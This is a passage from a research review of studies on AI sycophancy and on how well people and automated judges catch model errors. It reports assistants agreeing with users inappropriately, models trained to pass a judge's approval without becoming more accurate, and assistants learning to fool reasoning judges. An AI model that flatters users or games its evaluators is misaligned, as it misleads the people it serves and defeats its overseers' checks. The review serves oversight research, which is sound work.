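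The instructions affected whether the model kept a correct answer, but the top row shows that they did not change its knowledge. The version that best kept its correct answers got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and people trusted it less than the default.

The sycophantic versions, however, did not get higher ratings than the default. Accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% for the default to 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version, while ratings barely changed. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point, but a large difference is unlikely. A developer who tracked only satisfaction scores would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

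These users discussed policy questions, which had no correct answers, and never saw the factual test, so we can't conclude that they missed wrong answers. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this, and also that their instructions changed the assistant's tone along with how much it agreed with users. The ratings therefore measure what people liked, and some may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement.

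In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but an automated grader rated the final emails about equally good. For an easy task like complaining about a noisy neighbour, softer feedback doesn't seem to have made the emails worse.

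### Removing the flattery

Agreement and flattery usually come together in these experiments. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* separates them. Its developers had people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour, and they found that the ratings fell into three groups. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please. Excitement covers enthusiasm for the conversation. Uncritical agreement means supporting the user's view without disagreeing or questioning assumptions. The researchers tested the final scale on two samples of just under 300 people. Each cell below gives the correlations in the two samples:

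| | Trust in the chatbot | Quality of its information | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | +0.24, +0.25 | +0.26, +0.26 | +0.29, +0.32 |
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, +0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | +0.01, +0.07 |

Readers did notice uncritical agreement. In the first of these samples, they rated chatbots instructed to flatter and agree at an average of 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement, against 2.70 for chatbots instructed to challenge the user. But they didn't trust a chatbot any less for agreeing uncritically. This is the best evidence here that people notice such agreement and don't mind it, since the study measured both. The readers had help noticing, though, because they answered a questionnaire item about whether the chatbot had questioned the user's assumptions.

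The figures also give a hint of what would happen if developers removed the obsequiousness and left the agreement. Obsequious chatbots also tended to agree uncritically (correlations of 0.61 and 0.49), so some of the distrust of obsequiousness may have hidden a favourable response to agreement. The standard formula for comparing chatbots that seem equally obsequious is:

(r_AT − r_AO × r_OT) / √((1 − r_AO²) × (1 − r_OT²))

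Here r_AT is the correlation between agreement and trust, r_AO between agreement and obsequiousness, and r_OT between obsequiousness and trust. The result is about +0.19 in the first sample and +0.23 in the second. Among chatbots that seemed equally obsequious, readers trusted the more agreeable ones slightly more. The association stays positive after also controlling for excitement.

These are correlations between impressions, and a reader who already liked a chatbot may have rated it highly on everything. But the correlations suggest that removing the flattery would not stop an assistant from smoothly going along with users, and might even make them trust it more when it does. A developer who responds to complaints about flattery, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025, could receive fewer complaints while its assistant still agrees as readily as before.

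The readers also had not taken part in the conversations. The scale's developers suspect that people notice sycophancy less when it is directed at them, because those who think they are right will see agreement as appropriate. If so, users would notice less than these readers did, but no study cited here tested both groups on the same conversations.

### What raters' choices reward

Large datasets of human comparisons show whether people choose agreement when they have an alternative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took three public datasets and had a language model score how strongly each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less validating one.

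| | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Both responses equally validating | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for validation is weak, and much of it appears in cases where the user was right. This counts against the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. In the many cases where the responses tied on agreement, raters could not have voted for less of it.

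The exception is the 23.4 points for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena. Shapira and colleagues expected the bias to be strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, as Arena voters do. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. These data also don't show which voters overlooked the problem and which preferred support.

Models also agree most readily with the users who seem least likely to object. In a separate test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages with claims that needed correction or qualification, and varied how open the user sounded to disagreement. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages from users who sounded closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who sounded open to it. It seems plausible that users who are closed to disagreement are also worse at noticing when a model goes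 along with them, though the test did not examine this. If they are, multiplying the average failure rate by the average miss rate will understate how many failures go undetected.

### How some users catch it

Some users notice, and a few test for it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users most easily spotted stock praise, such as an answer that opened by calling an ordinary question fantastic.

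Other methods of detection don't depend on flattery. One user proposed deliberately bad ideas for a startup and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Another asked for an opinion while pretending to be somebody else. Users also rephrased questions to look for contradictions, or compared the answer with books, search results and other assistants. These are surprisingly good tests. A user who proposes a deliberately bad idea already knows the right answer, and even someone who doesn't know the subject can notice when an answer changes with their apparent opinion. Comparing assistants is less reliable if the user tells each one which answer they hope for, because all of them may give it.

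People who post about sycophancy on the forum have already noticed it, so their posts can't show how many users never do. The posts do show that some users notice it and don't mind. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation actively wanted affirming replies. Whether such a reply is a failure depends on what it affirms. Telling a lonely person that their feelings make sense is different from telling them that their friends are the problem, a pattern one user described with alarm.

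### Advice that moved people away from their first leanings

The strongest evidence against alarm comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much of a windfall to share with a stranger, or how much tax somebody owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions immediately and others after talking for up to four minutes with either an ordinary assistant or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

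The researchers compared the choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. If an assistant pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap between the two groups should widen.

| | Arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary assistant | 62% | 0.81 |
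| More sycophantic assistant | 77% | about 1.00 |

The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic, but it brought the groups closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. Participants' errors also shrank on questions with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic assistant, nearly all of the benefit disappeared, but the gap between the groups did not widen.

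One possible explanation is that people expect assistants to be agreeable and discount what they say. Suppose half of a user's ideas are good, and an assistant supports 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. A user who knows these rates should start with a 50% chance that an idea is good, then raise it to 60% after support or lower it to 20% after criticism. Because the assistant supports 75% of all ideas, the user's average belief is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, which matches the actual share of good ideas. A naive user who thinks the assistant supports only 10% of bad ideas would go to 90% after support and 10% after criticism, for an average of 70%, which is 20 percentage points too high.

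Users can do this kind of discounting without recognising a bad answer. When the assistant supports a bad idea, even the well-informed user's confidence in it rises from 50% to 60%. Users can therefore correct for sycophancy on average and still miss every instance of it. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, since people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings more than others did. But the study measured only the effect on decisions. Nobody asked participants whether the assistant had seemed biased, so the results don't show whether they noticed.

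On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. So participants didn't prefer the extra sycophancy, but they hardly penalised it either, even though it removed most of the advice's value.

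Conlon and Schwardmann's results are easier to reconcile with those of Cheng and colleagues than they first appear. In both studies, people stayed closer to their initial views when the assistant agreed with them more. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no group without an assistant, so they could not tell whether agreeable advice is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group and found that ordinary advice was better than none. The findings on people's preferences are also compatible if approval rises between a critical assistant and today's default and then levels off. In that case, developers have little to gain from making assistants more sycophantic, but they would lose some approval by making them less so.

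The decisions differ, however. Someone who leans towards saving a little more water for an imaginary farm has probably held that view for only a minute and has no pride invested in it. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake, as in politics or a family quarrel. Also, 38% of the ordinary assistant's arguments opposed the user's view. An assistant that helped with a plan without mentioning any objection would give the user much less information for judging it, however well they discounted the assistant's enthusiasm.

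### Receptiveness is not deference

People who like an agreeable assistant may be responding to its receptiveness, which is worth having. A receptive assistant shows that it has taken the user's reasons seriously, whereas a deferential one changes its verdict, or drops a needed objection, because the user would prefer that. The rewriting experiment by Isley and colleagues showed that common measures of sycophancy can confuse the two.

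The Social Sycophancy Scale has a similar problem, because a chatbot that supports a user who is right gets a high score for uncritical agreement. If researchers count approval of such replies as a failure to notice sycophancy, they will overstate how often users miss it. In the company logo example, the reply that politely questioned the cause was receptive without being deferential, so a manager who appreciated its politeness would not have overlooked any sycophancy.

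One experiment by Cheng and colleagues partly separates tone from verdict. They wrote each reply in a neutral style and in the style of a close friend. The verdict changed how far people thought they themselves were in the right, but the style had no detectable effect on that. The agreeable reply's lead in moral trust was more than half a point smaller when both replies were warm than when both were neutral, though this difference was only just statistically significant. A warmer manner might therefore recover some of the trust lost by disagreeing. It probably wouldn't recover all the approval, since people rated the agreeable verdict higher for quality in either style.

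There is less support for the idea that people need some agreement before they will listen to criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign, in the conversations they studied, that more supporting arguments made the opposing ones more effective. That analysis is only correlational, and listing reasons for a plan is not quite the same as acknowledging why someone favours it.

### Older and newer models

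None of these studies set out to test whether sycophancy becomes harder to notice as models grow more capable. Naveed and Fain used one model throughout, and Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o in all their experiments with users.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models, released up to September 2026, and counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Every model favoured the user's leaning on average, with no significant trend since 2024. The measure is fairly blunt, because about 27% of the responses contained no arguments either way and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced, which makes the models look more alike. On the stricter test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across 14 models, so some developers have almost eliminated the behaviour on those messages. If sycophancy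 is no more common than before, the remaining question is whether people now miss a larger share of it.

Conlon and Schwardmann came close to testing this by randomly assigning participants to GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. Participants found GPT-5.2 more useful and enjoyable. With ordinary instructions, both models narrowed the gap between the groups by similar amounts. When instructed to be more sycophantic, GPT-4o still narrowed it but GPT-5.2 did not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015).

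GPT-5.2 may have followed the instruction more thoroughly and given more one-sided advice, which would be a worse failure. Or its one-sided advice may have been more convincing, which would make the failure harder to notice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare conversations in which both models were equally one-sided and ask participants whether they had noticed.

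## Experiments on automated judges

Automated judges would be most useful if they caught failures that human raters miss. But they are trained on human writing, and often on human ratings too, so they may have the same weaknesses as people.

### Flattery, vagueness and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared what models and people prefer. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they collected 100 questions, had GPT-4o answer them, and had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature. In their example about exercise, the jargon version turns healthy blood pressure into "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the sycophantic version begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The model then rewrote the exaggerated answer to remove the feature, and the researchers compared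 the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

Three people chose between the answers in each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human verdict. Four reward models and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, which the models favored much more than people did, and lowest for lists, which people also favored.

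The prompted judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This is a poor result, because open flattery is the easiest form of sycophancy to notice. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on about 41% of the pairs. Two raters choosing by coin toss would disagree on 50%, so raters with similar averages can make very different choices on individual pairs.

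These figures don't measure how often the judges missed errors, because nobody had established that either answer in a pair was wrong. The preference for vague answers comes closest to this report's subject, because a vague answer makes fewer claims that anyone could show to be false.

The reward models seem to have learned an exaggerated version of a human preference. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from their training data, when only one response had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

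Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models to penalise the features. They took training comparisons in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the models to keep preferring the other response. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Nearly all of the gain came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

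The researchers describe these rises as overcorrection, since the models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did. But if people approve of too much agreement, a reward model that moves away from their choices on sycophancy could be improving, and a test that uses human preference as its standard can't show whether it is. A more practical drawback is that every added example puts the feature in the response that was already worse, so the model may learn to mark down technical terms, including those the reader needs.

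### Confident wording in peer review

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked most errors in assertive text. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tone also sways automated judges, using 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had accepted half of the papers and rejected the rest. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four styles: confident, cautious, typical of native English writers and typical of non-native ones. It was instructed to leave the claims and evidence unchanged, and all the versions were grammatical. Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time and rated them from 1 to 10.

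| Reviewer | Confident / cautious version scored higher | Accepted only when confident / only when cautious | Native-style / non-native-style version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% | 17% / 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% | 19% / 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% | 33% / 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 24% / 19% |
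| Qwen3 VL | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 19% / 17% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% | 37% / 34% |

The confident version won 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the cautious one, depending on the reviewer. The native style won only 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native style, and none of those differences was statistically significant. When a confident paper in the non-native style competed with a cautious one in the native style, all six reviewers favoured the confident paper, and the preference was statistically significant for four of them.

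Some of the changed decisions are noise. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rating of the same paper typically varied by more than a point from one run to the next, so many of its decisions would have changed without any rewriting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings varied by only about half a point, and its decisions changed overwhelmingly in one direction. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rated almost everything well above the acceptance threshold, so tone rarely changed their decisions.

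Caution seems to have lowered the reviewers' scores more than confidence raised them. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions lower than the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. However, the cautious versions differed much more from the originals in how much they hedged. They had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

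A hedge can also change what a sentence claims. In the researchers' example, "preserving" a paper's content becomes "seeking to preserve" it, which a reader could reasonably take as an admission that the method might have failed. The cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automated check of factual consistency, and the confident ones scored 0.965. Some of the lost marks may therefore have been fair, but this seems very unlikely to account for the one paper in five that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only in its confident version.

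The study measured approval and did not test whether reviewers could detect planted errors. Five of the six automated reviewers gave significantly higher scores to the confident versions of papers that human reviewers had rejected. Confident wording helped both weak and strong papers. Agreeing well with people on average did not prevent this bias, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human reviewers' scores of the original papers best but also had the most lopsided preference for confident wording.

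### A model trained on its own verdicts

Judges that can be swayed become a bigger problem when a model trains on their verdicts. Wen and colleagues showed this with stand-ins for human raters. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model judge itself. (This is Chenyu Zhou, who worked alone, and not the Zhou of Zhou and colleagues.)

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and grade-school word problems. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems and judged each one without access to the correct answer. Training then made answers like those it accepted more likely and answers like those it rejected less likely. Zhou tested the trained model on 1,319 other problems and checked its answers against the correct ones, which neither the judge nor the training had used. On average over three runs, the share of answers that the judge passed rose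 from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that was correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off. Zhou did this to produce many errors on a task with clear answers.

To see where the gap between approval and accuracy comes from, let a be the share of answers that are right, m the miss rate and r the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The formula for approval rates from the section on training and scale then becomes:

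pass rate = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × m

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

pass rate − a = (1 − a) × m − a × r

The term (1 − a) × m is the undetected failure rate. The term a × r is the share of all answers that are right but rejected. Since m is at most 1 and r is at least 0, the gap is at most 1 − a.

Before training, the miss rate was 65.1% and the judge rejected about 4% of right answers. The undetected failure rate was therefore 0.791 × 0.651, or 51%. Subtracting the few right answers that the judge rejected leaves a gap of about 51 points, so more than two-thirds of the final gap of 73.5 points existed before training. In the run where training had the least effect, the miss rate rose to 90.6% and the undetected failure rate to about 72%.

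| Setting | Right before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on, harder variants of the problems | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

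The bound is mostly arithmetic, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The version in the table makes one empirical assumption, that training leaves accuracy unchanged. The more informative result is how close the gap came to its limit when accuracy was low.

The gap can be small even when the judge misses many errors. With reasoning on, it was only 8.6 points because there were few wrong answers to approve, but after training the judge still approved 54% of them.

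Training changed the wrong answers in ways that made the judge miss more of them. Their number hardly changed, and Zhou scored them all with the original judge, so the higher miss rate came from the answers themselves. The wrong answers that fooled the judge were also shorter on average after training, so padding doesn't explain the higher miss rate. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap barely changed, which suggests that rewarding approval selected for errors the judge misses.

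On a smaller test set comparing judges of three model sizes, Qwen3-8B had the lowest miss rate before training, at 44%, and the highest after training, at 93%.

### Other judges and panels

An error that exploits one judge's quirks should not fool another. To test this, Zhou showed the same answers to judges that had not been used in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
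|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, where all three must approve | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge approved more of the errors after training. The larger Qwen models did somewhat better than the one used in training, but even the 14-billion-parameter model approved more than three-quarters of the wrong answers. These figures come from the run with the mildest effect. Over three runs, the panel approved an average of 65% of the wrong answers. It also rejected about 36% of the *right* answers, a major drawback for a safeguard.

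The panel failed mostly because each judge was bad at the task. Even if the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have approved 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers. It actually approved 55%, so the judges' tendency to make the same mistakes accounts for only about 8 percentage points.

Training a model on the approval of all three judges raised the panel's miss rate from 41% to 73% and did not change accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from approving 56% of the wrong answers to approving 85%.

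### Answering before judging

Zhou did find one change that worked, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and accept the model's answer only if the two matched. On a test with 128 problems, this *commit-first* judge approved 1.2% of wrong answers. The same model approved 71.9% when told instead to recompute the answer and reject when in doubt. It could see the answer it was judging in both cases. A Llama judge improved similarly, missing 3.5% of wrong answers when it committed first.

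Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 52, and a model gives 47 with tidy working. A judge that checks whether each line of the working looks right can easily accept 47, but one that has already written down 52 will detect the mismatch even if the working looks flawless.

If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its miss rate therefore can't be higher than its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge told to recompute had a miss rate far above 7%, so the answer it was grading must have influenced its calculation.

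Influence may not be the whole explanation. The ordinary judge's instructions also told it to solve the problem independently, but they listed the score before the explanation and allowed only 256 tokens in total. A language model does much of its calculation by writing out the steps, so a judge that gives its score first has little chance to calculate. Committing to an answer first makes the judge work out the problem, and the matching rule then keeps it from being persuaded. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

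A related judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, and Zhou used its verdicts as the training reward. This judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. It prevented the false progress, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

The method depends on a judge that can do the task. The same Qwen model got 21% of the problems right as a writer with its reasoning off and 97% as a commit-first judge, so the judge had a large advantage. The method worked less well on programming. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. When the small model judged its own programs, the gap between approval and actual success grew from 20 points with one program to 59 with 16. Committing first cut the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but a 14-billion-parameter judge did no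 better. For the small model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first slightly increased the gap, from 59 points to 64.

Comparing final answers also requires a correct answer that the judge can write down in advance, and a memo about the company logo has no single correct version. Matching conclusions would not reveal a missing caveat either, and omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

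The results did not always recur, even on school mathematics. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. All the trained models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the large gaps in the main experiment appeared only with reasoning off. A leading model in 2026 would get nearly all of these problems right. The closest parallel for such a model is a task at the limit of its ability, where it makes many errors, but a judge of similar ability would struggle to answer that task reliably itself.

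### Whether models make the same mistakes

A judge that often gets the answer wrong can still be useful if its mistakes differ from the writer's, because their answers then won't match. So it matters whether better models are more likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

Two large comparisons suggest that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by performance on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that models copied from one another would not distort the result. Mistakes were more similar in the more capable groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used 349 models from one leaderboard and 71 from another, and found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer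 if both were accurate. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this may come from the questions. Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer, while weak models also make careless mistakes that can lead to any of the wrong answers. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two good models will agree on the right answer and both get marked wrong.

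A higher correlation also does not mean more shared errors in total. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that judge the same false claims. If the models accept shares p and q of the claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

share that both accept = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

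If two weak models each accept 40% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, they both accept 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.24, or about 21%, of those claims. If two strong models each accept 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they both accept 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. Shared errors fall by more than two-thirds, but the second strong model rejects only 36% of the false claims that the first accepts, compared with 48% for the weak pair. As with the miss rate, checking becomes less effective even though fewer errors get through.

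Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. They took each model's verdicts from its outputs and also from probes, the kind of classifier that Wen and colleagues tried on their trained models. Pairing models from different families, a common precaution, helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate judges would probably help more than choosing unrelated ones.

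Researchers can find some of the errors two models share without knowing which claims are true. The researchers paired each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the researchers could show from contradictions alone that at least 2 to 11% were false. On simple factual statements, less than 3% were false.

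This check finds only errors that lead to contradictions. Two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look exactly like two models that are right. A judge trained to be consistent will contradict itself less often, so the check will find fewer of its errors even if it makes just as many.

The researchers also trained a detector to identify shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one true claim that both models had accepted, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64 to 66% on new ones. Guessing would give 50%. Using both models' activity together did not help. A probe trained to separate true claims from false ones did better, at 90%, which again suggests that a more accurate reader is more useful than a second one.

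These experiments tested only short, fixed claims, and the models gave yes-or-no verdicts without reasoning first. The results provide little evidence about errors in a long, well-argued response, where the quality of the writing could mislead every judge at once.

Some evidence of such shared tastes comes from hiring. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. For a given candidate, the evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters, with an average rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the evaluators could also see the candidate's CV, so style mattered less once they had facts to judge. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than its successor, GPT-5-mini, on letters alone, but lower when the CV was included.

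### Judges that reason first

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges are harder to fool when they reason before giving a verdict. The study used open-ended requests, which have no answer key. The researchers treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Only some of these judges reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained assistants on each judge's scores and checked the results with the large model.

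On a fixed set of responses, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the large model about equally well, but using them in training led to very different results. Assistants trained with the non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from those judges while their scores from the large model fell, which is the familiar pattern of over-optimisation. Assistants trained with the reasoning judges appeared to succeed, since they also earned high scores from the large model.

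The assistants had learned a strategy for getting high scores without giving better answers. It worked on both the large model and GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. On that benchmark, an assistant with only 8 billion parameters ranked above several much stronger models in creative writing. An assistant therefore does not need to be more capable than a judge to fool it, if training gives the assistant enough attempts.

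The result also shows the danger of using one model's verdicts as ground truth for another's. The researchers would have concluded from the scores alone that reasoning judges had solved the problem. The good result on fixed responses did not reveal the failure either.

### Stronger judges against stronger writers

Outside training, better judges do catch more errors. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost in step with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65%. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank as the writers got stronger, because both judges rejected fewer of the stronger writers' errors. Two judges that reasoned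 at length showed the same decline with stronger writers.

Harder problems did not make errors consistently harder for ordinary judges to catch. They mainly made judges reject more right answers, often because a judge had worked out a wrong answer of its own and compared the response with that. This weakens the idea that miss rates rise simply because people give better models harder work, at least for automated judges and problems with definite answers. (For the judges that reasoned at length, errors did become easier to catch on easier problems.)

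Newer judges appear in an October 2026 study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and five decision models, which return a verdict and a probability instead of written text. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked them, among other things, to find statements that a source document contradicted or did not support. The judges could see the source. The table gives balanced accuracy for GPT-6 Sol and three of the decision models, according to which models had written the responses:

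| Judge | Written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Written by Llama 2 | Written by Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| TypeSafe AI's Jev | 66% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66% | 62% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 80% | 78% | 81% |

Perplexity's model costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Sol and judged text by the weaker writers slightly better than GPT-6 Sol did. On text by the GPT models it performed close to chance, while GPT-6 Sol did about equally well on all three groups. A developer who tested the cheaper judge only on text by the weaker writers would have badly overestimated it.

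Much of the cheap judge's drop may be due to the number of errors per response, which was probably lower for the GPT models. The judge caught 96% of flawed responses with three or more errors but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of the responses with a single error, with a rate of 95% when the error was evident and 78% when it was subtle. It also wrongly flagged 29% of sound responses. Its confidence was not much of a guide to whether it was right, since across all the tasks it was at least 90% confident in 69% of its mistaken verdicts.

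A stronger judge can keep up with a stronger writer, but the clearest success came under favorable conditions. GPT-6 Sol was several generations newer than GPT-4 and had the source document. The judges tested by Zhou and colleagues had neither advantage, and nearly all of them missed more errors from stronger writers. None of these experiments tested the best judges of late 2026 on errors by the best writers of that time. A developer whose newest model has to judge itself has no lead of several generations, and would have to give the judge some other advantage, such as a source, a program that checks the answer, or an answer the judge wrote itself beforehand.

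## Records of deployed systems and reports of single cases

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the errors, assigned the false conclusions or chose the questions. Records of deployed assistants contain mistakes that models made on their own, while responding to people who wanted the answer. But these records rarely come with ground truth, and they include only what users typed next, so researchers can't directly observe what users thought.

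### A hundred thousand conversations

For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) searched 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations for failures. The conversations came from WildChat, a public dataset collected from people who had free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for the release of their chats.

Language models labelled the conversations, because checking just one can take a person a lot of research. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 first tagged each turn with signals, such as a factual error by the assistant or frustration from the user. Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

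| Verdict | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | – |
| Invisible (no reaction from the user) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible (the user objected, corrected or complained) | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed (the user reacted to some problems but not others) | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, which can overlap. Two of them resemble failures described in the opening section. In a *confidence trap*, the assistant gives wrong information with unwarranted certainty, often backed by invented details and real-sounding sources, and the user doesn't challenge it. In a *silent mismatch*, the assistant gives a competent answer to a question the user didn't ask. For example, a tenant who asks how to end a lease early might get a tidy guide to giving notice at the end of the term. The most common type is the *walkaway*, in which the conversation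 stops with the request unresolved and the user doesn't complain.

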